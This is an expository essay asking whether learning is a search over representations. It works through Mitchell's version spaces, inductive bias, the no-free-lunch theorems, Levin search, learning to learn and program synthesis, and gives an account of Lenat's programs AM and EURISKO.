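# Is learning a search over representations, and does that explain general intelligence?

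## What it means to call learning a search

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies programs that improve through examples or experience, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Since the 1970s, many researchers have described this kind of learning as a search, in which the learner looks through a set of candidate rules, programs or internal settings for one that fits.

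Describing learning as a search matters because it bears on what separates a system that does one job from one with general capability, meaning the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including ones its builders did not foresee. If learning is search, general intelligence may require more search or better search. Or search may be the easy part, and deciding where to look may be the hard part. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they use "search" for several different activities.

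Here, search means a process that proposes candidates, evaluates them, and uses the results to choose the next ones. The search space is the set of candidates the process can propose. A representation is the vocabulary, or set of internal features, that a system uses to describe its inputs and candidate answers.

### Twelve objects and thirty-six rules

A learner looks at objects that differ in shape (circle, square or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 objects. A trainer has a class of these objects in mind and, when shown an object, says whether it belongs to the class. The learner has to work out the class from these answers.

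The learner can describe a class only by filling three slots, for size, colour and shape, each with a particular value or the word "any". One such rule is "Large, any colour, circle". The shape slot has four possible fillings and the other two have three each, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 rules. The slots and their vocabulary are the learner's representation, the 36 rules are its search space, and evaluation means checking a rule against the trainer's answers so far.

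The trainer shows a large red circle and answers yes. A rule fits only if every slot holds either the object's own value or "any", and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules do. Next comes a large blue circle, again a yes. The colour slot must now hold "any", which leaves 4. A large red square gets a no, and only the rules with "circle" in the shape slot exclude it while keeping the circles, so 2 remain: "large, any colour, circle" and "any size, any colour, circle". These disagree about small circles and about nothing else, so a small circle is the useful thing to ask about. The trainer shows a small red one and answers no. One rule is left, "large, any colour, circle", and with it the learner can classify the eight objects it has never seen. (They all come out as no.)

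A list of 36 candidates is short enough to check one by one, which is barely a search. But twenty attributes with two values each give 3²⁰ rules of this form, about 3.5 billion, so the result of testing one candidate has to guide the choice of the next. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, addressed this problem in a technical report, *An analysis of generalization as search problem* (1979), and then in the journal article that became the standard statement of the idea, *Generalization as search* (1982). He treated concept learning, which means forming a general description from examples and non-examples, as a search problem. He sorted the existing programs by their search strategies, and compared what the strategies could learn and how much computation they needed.

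Mitchell's own strategy relies on some rules being more general than others. He called the set of rules that still fit the examples the version space, and the learner tracks only its two ends, the most specific rules and the most general ones. In the toy world, the first example sets the specific end to "large, red, circle", and the second loosens it to "large, any colour, circle". The general end starts at "any size, any colour, any shape". The square tightens it to "any size, any colour, circle", and the small circle tightens it to "large, any colour, circle". The two ends are now the same, so only that rule remains, and the learner has found it without listing all 36 rules.

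Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli wrote in 1986 that the space of possible definitions is vast, so the central problem is to constrain the search with whatever data, assumptions and knowledge are available. Most research at the time relied mainly on the data. The toy world suggests that the assumptions deserve at least as much attention.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Without the slots, the learner has to consider every possible way of sorting the 12 objects into yes and no, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 labellings. The same four examples fix the answers for four objects and leave the other eight free, so 2⁸ = 256 labellings remain. For any unseen object, such as the small blue circle, 128 of these labellings say yes and 128 say no, so the learner has stored four facts without learning anything about the other eight objects. Further examples don't help, because each one gives the answer only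 for the object shown. Even after eleven examples, two labellings remain, and they differ on the twelfth object.

So the examples alone reduce the possible labellings from 4,096 to 256. Allowing only rules with three slots reduces them from 256 to 1, which determines the label of every unseen case.

Whatever does that job is called an inductive bias, a term that does not imply unfairness here. Mitchell (1980) defined it as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than fit with the examples. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) concluded, as the toy world shows, that a learner without a bias can do no better than random guessing on cases it has not observed. This follows from counting, so it holds however fast the computer is.

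Bias comes in degrees. Suppose the shape slot may hold any combination of shapes, such as "circle or triangle", while the other slots stay as they were. That gives 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 rules. The same four examples rule out all but two, which classify large triangles differently.

| Example shown | Slot rules left (of 36) | With combined shapes (of 63) | Any labelling (of 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red circle: yes | 8 | 16 | 2,048 |
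| Large blue circle: yes | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Large red square: no | 2 | 4 | 512 |
| Small red circle: no | 1 | 2 | 256 |
| Unseen objects now settled (of 8) | 8 | 6 | 0 |

A small space of rules makes learning quick but can easily leave out the correct rule. The 36-rule learner does best in this table only because the trainer happened to have one of those 36 rules in mind. If the trainer had been thinking of large circles and large triangles, that learner would have given confident wrong answers, and the 63-rule learner would have needed just one more example to get everything right.

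A bias can also come from the order in which a learner tries candidates, without ruling any out. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, distinguished a representational bias, which defines the candidates in the space, from a procedural bias, which sets the order in which the learner visits them. A preference for simple hypotheses is procedural. A learner with all 4,096 labellings available could try the 36 slot rules first and turn to the other 4,060 only if all of those fail. On the four examples above, it would give the same answers as the restricted learner, but it could still try other labellings if no slot rule matched the trainer's class.

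No order is best for every purpose. Gordon and desJardins pointed to the "no-free-lunch" theorems of the early 1990s, which establish that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. For each labelling that makes a guess about the small blue circle right, there is an otherwise identical one that makes it wrong. One learner can still be much better than another on the problems that actually turn up. But the theorems mean that "the system searched and found the rule" never fully explains why it generalised well. Its success also depends partly on how well its bias fits the world, and that fit needs its own explanation.

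### Three things called search

So far the learner has looked for a rule inside a representation that somebody else fixed. Researchers also call it search when a system looks for the representation itself, or looks for the answer to a particular problem using a representation it already has. An example that Utgoff and Mitchell worked through by hand contains all three kinds of search.

Their imagined program solves integrals by applying rewriting steps. Given the integral of cos⁷x, it can succeed by splitting off one cosine, writing the remaining cos⁶x as (cos²x)³, replacing cos²x with 1 − sin²x, substituting u for sin x, and multiplying out. This leaves the polynomial 1 − 3u² + 3u⁴ − u⁶, which is easy to integrate. Finding that chain among all the steps the program might have tried is a search for an answer. This is run-time search, which happens while a system is solving a particular problem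 and not during training. A chess program does the same sort of thing when it looks many moves ahead. The program can solve the integral this way without learning anything.

The program could also learn when the chain is worth trying. That is a search for a rule, of the same kind as the search for large circles. The fifth and seventh powers of cosine are yeses and an even power is a no. Here the learner gets stuck. Its language has terms for particular exponents, for integers and for real numbers, and no expression in it covers 5 and 7 while leaving the even power out. Every candidate fails, and more searching in the same space is useless. Utgoff and Mitchell treat such a failure as proof that the language is inappropriate, provided the trainer has made no mistakes. (The toy learner would be in the same position if the trainer went on to answer yes to a small red square: none of the 36 rules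 would fit.)

The program needs a new term, and looking for one is a search for a representation. Utgoff and Mitchell described two ways to propose terms. One combines old terms. It would propose "5 or 7", which fits the examples but doesn't cover the ninth power. The other works backwards through the successful solution. The last step required a polynomial. To get one, the power to which 1 − sin²x is raised had to be a whole number, so the original exponent minus one had to be even. The resulting condition is "odd integer", a concept the language did not have.

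People had supplied the analysis with a list of the rewriting steps, a definition of what counts as solvable, and knowledge about search in general. Utgoff and Mitchell themselves thought such analysis was generally too difficult to rely on alone, and that combining existing terms was unlikely to produce anything as new as "odd integer".

Sometimes searching for a representation only means choosing among features the learner already has. Gordon and desJardins imagine a learner that has to predict which blocks will stay put on a table. A small blue cube stays and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner biased towards describing blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, and it will be wrong about the next small blue sphere, while one that uses shape will be right. Both conclusions fit the two examples perfectly, so more examples are needed to decide between them.

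Gordon and desJardins arranged these searches in tiers. At the bottom, a system searches for hypotheses. One tier up, it searches for a bias, which determines what the bottom tier can propose and in what order. A third tier can search for the biases that govern the second, and in 1995 they knew of no system that went higher. They acknowledged that a system that shifts its bias is itself just another bias, which makes the tiers seem unnecessary, but argued that separate tiers are easier to build, debug and supply with expert knowledge. These are good engineering reasons, but they don't show that a learner with more tiers has escaped the need for a starting bias, since its top tier also has a space and a search order that no higher tier chose.

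Training a neural network, the kind of system behind most present-day AI, changes its numerical weights in small steps that reduce its error on examples. The same changes alter both the network's internal features and how it uses them, so whether to count training as one search or two is partly a matter of convention. Run-time search remains distinct, because a network can either produce an answer in a single pass without trying alternatives or generate many candidates and check them.

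### Hall's argument

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, used the idea of search to say what he thought AI was missing. He made the argument in "Learning and search", an early 2010 post on the blog of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation with an interest in nanotechnology and AI. His CV lists him as the institute's president in 2009 and 2010. The post was part of a series on whether AI is possible, and Hall thought that it was.

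Hall begins by conceding that the AI of his day could handle any particular well-specified task, given enough human programming effort aimed at it. By "well-specified" he means that programmers can lay out a static ontology in advance, though others use the word for tasks whose answers someone can check. An ontology in Hall's sense includes names for concepts and also the code to recognise, predict, simulate and perform whatever one would expect of a person who understands them. Much of the progress of early AI, he says, consisted of building such ontologies by hand.

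People are different because they form concepts all the time. Hall cites estimates that people learn between one and ten new words a day throughout their lives, and he stresses that old concepts also split, merge, fade and come back. He attributes the robustness of human intelligence to this fluidity. Researchers had done much less work on it than on writing down existing concepts, and he says this is because writing concepts down produces a useful machine sooner.

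Hall says search is the most general method available for forming concepts. He thinks a search that is properly set up can probably invent a fairly sophisticated concept. But since AM, Douglas Lenat's 1970s program for discovering mathematical concepts, researchers have seen searches stall, and the next concept needs another set-up. In the toy world, this means someone has to choose the slots again. Hall takes it as generally accepted that some sort of evolutionary search goes on in the brain (a stronger claim than the neuroscience supported), but he says nobody has a good understanding of the system that controls the search, sets up its spaces and defines success. He concludes that the key to general AI is such a system, a high-level organisation that can guide one focused search after another so that the resulting concepts grow in number and work together.

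Hall's examples are weaker than his argument. One is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hall credits it with inventing startling new strategies during play. Deep Blue searched for moves, using a way of scoring positions that its engineers had largely built beforehand. It did not keep any strategies that spectators saw in its play as new concepts for the next game. Its run-time search is therefore little evidence about whether search can extend a representation. His other example, robots that acquired concepts through simulated evolution, is closer to the evidence he needs.

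In a follow-up post, Foresight Institute's *Analogical Quadrature*, Hall applied the same idea to analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". If concepts are points in a space of many dimensions, simple arithmetic gives the answer, D = C + B − A. The hard part is finding a mapping of concepts to points for which the arithmetic gives the right answers. Symbolic programs avoid that problem, but their operations and concepts are hand-coded, and there is no clear way for a machine to extend them. Hall guessed that search would have to find both the mappings and the new operations, but he did not say what would set up those searches.

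### Four positions

Some researchers hold that all learning is search, and that training a neural network differs from the toy learner only in the space it covers and the way it moves through that space. Others extend Hall's doubt and argue that search cannot supply its own representation, which leaves the most important part of intelligence outside the search. A third group thinks that representations learned from data make search practicable, and that search using them produces general capability. A fourth group thinks that trained networks are already general without searching at run time. If so, search might explain how such a network came about but not what it does with a new problem.

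## The case that all learning is search

If all learning is search, then a chess program, a child picking up a word, a physicist guessing at a law and a neural network in training are all doing the same kind of thing, and the limits of search apply to all of them. People have argued that all learning is search using psychology, the theory of computation, theorems about what any search can achieve and, more recently, what they find inside trained networks.

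### One process for puzzles and rules

Psychologists used to treat solving a problem and discovering a rule as separate subjects. Herbert Simon, who helped found both AI and cognitive psychology, argued from the 1970s on that one process accounts for both.

Someone solving a puzzle starts from a position, makes a move, compares the result with the goal and picks the next move accordingly. Someone looking for a rule does the same, except that the positions are candidate rules, a move changes a rule, and the goal is a rule that fits the examples. Rule discovery is more complicated because the learner moves through a space of examples as well as a space of rules, and its place in one guides its next step in the other. In the toy world, for instance, the last two rules made a small circle the useful example to see next.

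An experimenter choosing what to measure next can also be described as searching. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon argued that scientists are problem solvers, and he tested this against his memories of some of his own work. This is weak evidence, because someone who has spent his career describing thought as search will probably remember his own thinking that way. The argument does show that the same vocabulary can describe problem solving and scientific discovery, but it doesn't settle whether human minds learn by search.

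### Trying every program

Simon's picture doesn't specify which space the learner searches. The broadest choice is the space of all computer programs, which includes every rule a computer could follow. As Furman (2026) recounts in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what an ideal learner would do with that space. Infinitely many programs fit any set of observations, so the learner has to favor some over others, and Solomonoff's learner favors short ones. A program of L bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The learner drops the programs that contradict the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest.

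On any sequence of data, the ideal learner's total loss exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a constant that depends on how complicated the rival is, not on the data. This guarantee does not assume that the data came from a simple program. Furman warns that some popular versions are circular because they do assume this, and then conclude that preferring simple programs is best.

No computer can run this learner, because some programs never stop and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin found a way around this problem for tasks where a verifier can check a proposed answer. His method runs all programs side by side and gives each program of L bits about 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time, so a program that never stops uses up only its own share. If some program needs t steps to produce a correct answer, it will have run them once the total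 reaches about 2ᴸ × t steps.

Suppose t is 1,000. For L = 20, 2²⁰ is about a million, so the method needs about a billion steps, which take one second on a processor that does a billion steps a second. For L = 100, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰, so the method needs about 1.27 × 10³³ steps. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 million years. Yet a 100-bit program is short, taking up only as much space as 12.5 characters of plain text.

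Still, the factor 2ᴸ does not grow with the size of the problem. If the fastest possible method for some kind of puzzle fits into 20 bits, Levin's search is never more than about a million times slower than that method, however large the puzzle gets, even though the search has no built-in knowledge of puzzles.

But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Theorists usually ignore this, because program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one to the other. In Levin's method, however, search time doubles with each extra bit, so a vocabulary that shortens the program from 100 bits to 20 cuts the search by a factor of 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴. Even a search over all possible programs therefore depends heavily on having the right terms, just as the integration program needed the term "odd integer".

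### How much a search has to be told

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) quantifies this kind of dependence. It builds on Mitchell's view of learning as search, and describes every search problem by a space of candidates, a target set of acceptable candidates within that space, and an information resource that the searcher can consult, such as a training set or a score for each candidate. At each step, the searcher uses what it has seen so far to set the probability of trying each candidate next. It then draws a candidate according to those probabilities, consults the resource about it, and adds the result to its record.

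If k of the N candidates in a space are acceptable, a blind guess lands in this target set with probability p = k/N. Montañez proved that any given search method can reach a success rate of q per guess on at most a fraction p/q of all possible problems.

The toy world shows why. All 4,096 labellings of the 12 objects are allowed and one is correct, so p is 1/4,096. Suppose q is one half. For any fixed information it has received, the learner spreads a total probability of 1 over the labellings (averaged across its guesses if it makes several). At most two labellings can get a half each, so the learner does well on at most 2 of the 4,096 possible targets, a fraction equal to p/q.

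The general proof works the same way. The probability that a method assigns to the target, averaged over all targets of size k, is exactly k/N, or p. If more than a fraction p/q of the targets received probability q or more, the average would exceed p. This is true for every possible body of information, so it is also true across all pairings of targets with information. A method can therefore beat blind guessing by b bits, or a factor of 2ᵇ, on at most one problem in 2ᵇ. The same limit applies when the problem is fixed and the search strategies vary, so choosing a strategy blindly is no better than choosing a problem blindly.

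It may seem that learning should then hardly ever work. But the count includes every pairing of a target with a body of information, and in nearly all of those pairings the information has nothing to do with the target, or misleads. A real trainer gives answers about the class that the trainer actually has in mind. Mutual information measures this connection as the number of bits that one learns about the target, on average, from seeing the data. Montañez derived a second bound from it:

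q ≤ (I + D + 1) / log₂(1/p)

Here I is the mutual information, D measures how predictable the target was before any data arrived, and the 1 allows for success by chance. The denominator is the number of bits needed to specify the target, which is 12 for one labelling out of 4,096.

If every labelling is equally likely, D is zero, and four yes-or-no answers carry at most 4 bits, so the success rate cannot exceed 5/12, or 42%. The actual rate is 1 in 256, far below this bound. Now suppose that the trainer always picks one of the 36 slot rules, each with the same chance. D rises to 12 − log₂36, about 6.8 bits, which leaves 5.2 bits for the examples to supply. A learner that assumes slot rules therefore starts with more than half of the 12 bits it needs.

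In a larger example from Montañez, a learner has to label 100 objects with fewer than ten mistakes. Because some mistakes are allowed, finding an acceptable labeling takes 59 bits of information instead of 100. The learner's chance of success is then at most roughly the number of bits that the training data carry about the correct labels, divided by 59.

Two follow-up papers examine what the learner itself contributes. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) defines a method's bias towards a target as its average success on that target minus the success of blind guessing. Its main result, that a search without bias does no better than chance, extends Utgoff and Mitchell's point, but it follows almost immediately from the definition and so deserves less weight than the title suggests. The more useful result is that a method's biases over all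 targets of a given size add up to zero, so its gains on some targets are offset by losses on others.

Lauw, Macias and colleagues (2019) then showed in *The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* that strongly favouring some answers limits a learner's flexibility. They average the probability the learner gives each answer over all the data it might receive, and measure flexibility by how widely the resulting distribution is spread. In the toy world the maximum is 12 bits. A learner that on average puts half of its probability on one particular labelling can have at most about 7 bits, and a learner that always gives the same answer has zero. General capability needs flexibility, so this limits how much of it can come from building in the answers.

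### Searching for the space itself

If learning depends so heavily on bias, a defender of the search view needs to explain where that bias comes from. One reply is that a learner can search for its bias too. Gordon and desJardins described this higher level of search in words, and Baxter (2020) formalized it mathematically in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*.

Baxter's learner has a family of search spaces instead of one, and it is given many related tasks from the same environment. It looks for a space that contains a good rule for every task so far. The aim is for that space to contain good rules for future tasks too. One of his examples is face recognition, where recognizing Mary and recognizing John are separate tasks, but the same features of faces may well work for both.

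The features can come from a neural network with W adjustable weights, which turns each input into k features. Each task then needs only its own simple combination of those k numbers. Baxter showed that, for a fixed accuracy, n tasks need at most on the order of k + W/n examples each. The W/n term shrinks as n grows because examples from all the tasks are used to learn the same features.

With 10 features and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, a task learned alone needs about 10,010 examples. When 100 tasks are learned together, each needs 110, and with 1,000 tasks, each needs 20. Once the features are learned, a new task from the same environment needs only about 10. However, the guarantee for new tasks requires the learner to have trained on a number of tasks that grows in proportion to the number of weights. These figures are upper limits on the examples needed, so they strongly suggest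 that learning tasks together helps, but proving it would require matching lower limits.

Search can find a representation, and we can say how much data that takes. But someone still has to supply the family of spaces, which Baxter calls the hyper-bias. If no small set of features suits the environment, every set the learner could find will be poor. Baxter thinks bias learning can never remove this guesswork, but he argues that a hyper-bias can be much weaker than a bias, because it is far easier to assume that some good set of features exists than to say what they are. That seems right, and it is close to what happened in computer vision, where networks that learn their own features replaced hand-made features.

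### A network that found a method

The arguments so far concern what search could do, but Furman hypothesizes that today's systems already do it. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would then work because it is a feasible form of program search. On this view, training is a search for simple programs that explain the data, as in Solomonoff's ideal learner, but by completely different means. Furman says that many researchers at leading AI companies already believe some version of this hypothesis.

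A neural network is trivially a program, since a computer runs it, so the word needs a definition here. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that took every input could be a lookup table that lists every question with its answer.

The clearest evidence comes from a small network that researchers trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37 because the count starts again at 113. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on a fraction of them, such as 30%. It soon got all of those right but did no better than chance on the rest, so it had in effect stored a table of answers. The researchers kept training it, although its error on the training sums was already close to the minimum. Within a few thousand more steps, it went from chance to nearly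 perfect on sums it had never seen.

Inside the network, researchers found a method based on trigonometry. It works like this:

1. The first layer places each number on a circle, as a clock face does, and records the position as a cosine and a sine.
2. The middle layers combine the two positions with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This adds the two angles, and on a circle adding angles is the same as adding hours.
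3. For every possible answer, the last step takes the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 when the answer is right.

One circle would hardly be enough, because an answer wrong by one hour still scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, with the numbers going round each at a different speed. On a circle where each hour moves the hand 50 places, for instance, the same wrong answer scores −0.94. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total. Researchers disabled these parts of the network and confirmed that it depends on them.

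The table and the trigonometry fit the training sums equally well, so an inductive bias, in the previous section's sense, must have determined which one the network ended up using. Furman attributes the result to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that the researchers applied during training, but doubts how well that explanation applies beyond this experiment.

InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, is a less tidy example. One of its units responds to dogs' heads and takes its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses the same low-level parts for different objects, much as a programmer reuses subroutines.

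Such cases show that training can find real methods, which is more than many people expected, but not that it usually does. Furman concedes that results this clean are very rare, but argues that neuroscientists who probed the chip of an old games console one transistor at a time would also fail to find the game's program, although it is certainly there. The comparison is fair, but if a network is expected to look messy when its program is hard to read, then messy networks can't count against the hypothesis. Support for it has to come from a few clean cases and from indirect evidence, such as the finding that separately trained networks end up with similar internal features. That finding fits the hypothesis, but it fits several others too.

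The theory also has a gap, which Furman points out. Programs are discrete, so changing one operation gives a different program. A network's weights vary smoothly, and they can move from implementing one program to implementing another without crossing any obvious boundary. The claim that "training searches for simple programs" is not quite precise until someone defines where one program ends and the next begins.

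### Does "search" cover everything?

Some versions of the case define search so broadly that calling learning a search explains almost nothing about any particular learner. In Montañez's account of classification, the learner gets the whole training set at the start and makes a single query, which is the rule it outputs. It need not test and reject candidates along the way, so even a lookup table or a formula counts as a search. His theorems hold for all learners because the definition is this broad, but for the same reason they can't explain how a learner arrives at its answer.

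Under the narrower meaning of search used here, in which earlier results guide the choice of the next candidate, the claim that all learning is search is substantive but false. Fitting a straight line to points by least squares is learning from examples, and a formula gives the best line directly. A program that stores every example and copies the answer of the nearest one also learns without testing alternatives. Mathematicians may have found the least-squares formula by searching, but that search is not part of fitting the line.

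Describing learning as search is still useful because it shows what the hard cases have in common. Planning a route, proving a theorem, finding a rule and evolving an organism all involve spaces that grow exponentially. Each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so a hundred of them give about 10³⁰. More hardware only divides that number by a constant. If each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons could check combinations on its own, each would still have more than 10¹⁹ to get through. Anything that learns well in a large space must therefore be avoiding enumeration somehow, and the search description leads us to ask how but doesn't explain it.

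### Searching or building

Gradient descent is the search procedure that trains neural networks. At each step it computes the changes to all the weights at once, using an amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of weights.

By the definition above, this is a search. The current weights are the candidate, the error is the evaluation, and the result determines the next candidate. But it is an odd search, since it never compares rival candidates or goes back to try another branch. Furman expects training to be closer to constructing a program than to enumerating programs, and chose the term "program synthesis" partly for that reason. (A reader with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected that enumeration is one of the first techniques students of program synthesis learn, so the term does little to distinguish construction from enumeration.) The guess is that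 simple programs lie on the way to more complicated ones that share their parts, so training can add one piece at a time.

Searching and building make different things easy to learn. The computation needed for enumeration depends on the length of the answer, while the computation needed for building depends on whether there is a path to the answer with a visible improvement at every step.

In parity problems, a learner's accuracy doesn't reveal partial progress. Suppose a learner sees strings of 30 bits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, and has to find out which positions count. If ten of them do, a learner that has identified nine still predicts no better than chance. A reader commenting on *Deep learning as program synthesis* pointed out that the work a network needs here grows roughly as nᵏ, for k relevant positions out of n. That gives 27,000 for three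 positions out of 30 and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for ten. Constants aside, the work of trying every set of positions in turn grows at the same rate. A learner that uses ordinary algebra instead of searching does far better. Each example is an equation about which positions count, and with somewhat more than 30 random, error-free examples the learner can almost always solve the equations in a few tens of thousands of operations, however many positions count.

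Furman gives a sharper example. Cryptographers use short programs whose output no fast procedure can tell from random noise. A large enough network could hold such a program in its weights, and an ideal learner with unlimited time would find it there. Gradient descent can't find it in any reasonable time, because doing so would break the cryptography. What a network learns early in gradient descent also affects what it can learn later, which isn't true of the ideal learner. So unlike Solomonoff's ideal learner, deep learning at best finds only the simple programs it can reach by gradual improvement, and nobody yet has a good general account of which ones those are.

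### Counting problems that nobody meets

Montañez and colleagues report a different objection to the theorems about all possible problems. A critic named McDermott holds that no-free-lunch results matter little in practice, because people build algorithms for particular kinds of problem and never face the full set. Montañez and colleagues answer that their own results measure the share of problems that are favourable, not average performance over all problems, and that these results don't require the full set either. Montañez had made a similar point earlier, that favourable problems stay rare however likely each one is to arise.

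This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. The 36 slot rules make up less than 1% of the 4,096 labellings, but if the trainer only thinks of slot rules, the slot learner succeeds every time and the other labellings don't matter. Montañez acknowledges that an algorithm can expect a net gain only if the problems in the world are skewed towards those that suit it. The theorems therefore make an algorithm's success depend on which problems the world presents, and we can't find that out by counting the possible ones.

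There is good reason to think that the world favors some patterns over others. Fewer than one in half a million long strings of bits have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short descriptions. Yet ordinary text, photographs and recordings compress by far more than that, so the data people care about are a tiny and very regular fraction of all possible data. Furman adds that to approximate an arbitrary smooth function, a network needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is impractical for a photograph with a million pixels. Networks of practical size classify photographs well, so the functions they learn can't be arbitrary.

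A preference for simplicity seems to suit such a world, and the same preference would apply in every domain, which makes the search account attractive as an explanation of general intelligence. One commenter on Furman's essay objected that if a general preference for simple programs were all that mattered, it should make little difference which network design engineers choose, or whether they add altered copies of the examples to the training set. Both make a clear difference to how well networks generalise. An engineer who adds mirror images of the training photographs gives the network a fact that the preference for short programs had not supplied, that a cat facing left is still a cat when it faces right.

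## The case that search cannot supply its own representation

A learner needs facts like the one about mirror images, and in most working systems an engineer supplies them. Some critics of the search view think the intelligence lies in the engineer's contribution. They argue that people choose the terms in which a system describes its problems, and the search succeeds or fails within those terms. Part of their evidence comes from programs that stalled. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and argued on logical grounds that no learner can acquire a basic concept by searching for it.

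### A program with 115 concepts

Hall's example of a search that stalls was AM, a program Lenat built for his doctorate at Stanford. AM is a good test case because nobody gave it a problem to solve. Lenat (1976) wrote in *AM* that its only goal was to work on the most interesting tasks available, and that it produced new concepts as a result.

AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, equality and deletion. It had no concept of number or proof. Each concept was a record in the programming language Lisp, with about 25 slots, including ones for a definition, examples, generalisations and a numerical rating of its worth. Most slots were blank.

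Lenat also wrote about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which could fill in a slot, create a new concept, or add a task to a list called the agenda. Whenever the program had found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added the task of generalising that concept to the agenda, with the reason that a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. The program's whole control structure was a loop in which it turned the reasons for each task into a priority, took the top task, ran the relevant heuristics and went back to the agenda.

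AM was an unusual search because its heuristics generated the possible next steps. It could reach only what Lenat's rules could produce, and removing a heuristic made the search space smaller. A chess program, by contrast, can generate every legal move and uses heuristics to shorten the list, so removing one leaves more moves to consider.

### From equality to prime numbers

Lenat's program AM arrived at numbers through its test for equality. It found very few equal sets, so it generalised the test to check only whether two lists have the same length. An operation called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length identical. Haase (1986) explains in *Discovery Systems* that CANONIZE found one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). These rows of Ts behave like counting numbers, and Lenat renamed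 them "Numbers".

In the run that Lenat printed, AM defined numbers at task 44 and multiplication at task 57. Reversing multiplication led it to the divisors of a number, and from there it went on as follows:

1. Task 65 filled in examples. The program listed the divisors of 26 numbers (for 6, they are 1, 2, 3 and 6).
2. Task 66 came from a heuristic that recommends extreme cases, which here meant numbers with very few divisors. No number had none, and only the number 1 had one. The program found 24 numbers with two divisors and made a new concept for them. It also found 11 with three, and all of these were perfect squares.
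3. Task 67 took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Every root had exactly two. For example, 169 has the divisors 1, 13 and 169, and its root, 13, has 1 and 13. The converse also held. The program put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised its interest score for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600.

The user then typed an instruction to call these numbers "primes".

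By task 80, AM was examining the ways to write a number as a product. It conjectured the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes. A similar study of sums led it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM could not prove anything, and on its own it found nothing new to mathematics, but it had started from sets and nobody had directed it toward these results.

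AM then did worse the further it got from the concepts it had started with. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties and dropped it. It picked out the numbers without whole-number square roots, but never came close to fractions, let alone irrational numbers. It never mastered remainders, "greater than" or greatest common divisors, and its number theory went no further.

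### Lenat's two explanations

Lenat's first explanation was that AM had developed new concepts but was still using its original heuristics. Rules for exploring sets don't help much with primes. People usually learn what is worth trying with primes by working on them for a while, which is why Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight".

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as another subject to explore, so that it might discover them as its predecessor had discovered numbers. It stored its heuristics as records that other heuristics could inspect and change. A project note, *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), gives the example of a heuristic that destroys any record that forces the program to keep too many statistics, and that might eventually apply to itself.

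Generating good heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected. He reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the operations that had turned good mathematical concepts into other good ones turned good heuristics into useless and often harmful rules. This made him ask why AM had worked.

His second explanation was Lisp. AM represented a mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp code that recognises examples, and it made new concepts by altering the code. For example, its test for equal lists checks that the first elements match, then applies the same test to the rest of each list. Deleting only the comparison of first elements leaves a test of whether both lists run out at the same time. The new test therefore recognises lists of the same length, and counting depends on this idea of equal length.

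Lisp has mathematical foundations, so when AM made small changes to short Lisp expressions, the results were often mathematically meaningful. Lenat and John Seely Brown developed this diagnosis in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They gave representation a crucial role in forming theories and asked where the meaning of AM's concepts resides.

Rules of thumb have no such tie to Lisp. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example with three rules for treating acid spills with lime, one each for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, a program might replace "lime" with "lye", a similar chemical, in all three rules. The new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where the lime only had to neutralise the acid. The new rule for sulphuric acid fails because the lime also had to form an insoluble compound that settles out, and the compound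 that lye forms dissolves. The text of the three rules doesn't show this difference. If each rule also had a slot for the reason it works, a program could limit the substitution to the rules where it is safe.

Lenat rebuilt EURISKO's language along these lines. He spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, for different kinds of conditions, actions and properties, until small changes usually produced something meaningful again. The program then worked in eight fields, from number theory to chip design. Its best-known success was winning a 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of warships. Lenat had gone through the program's results every twelve hours or so, and he claimed about 60% of the credit for the win. EURISKO never learned to improve its own control code. Lenat had stored that code where the program could change it, but the changes always caused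 bugs.

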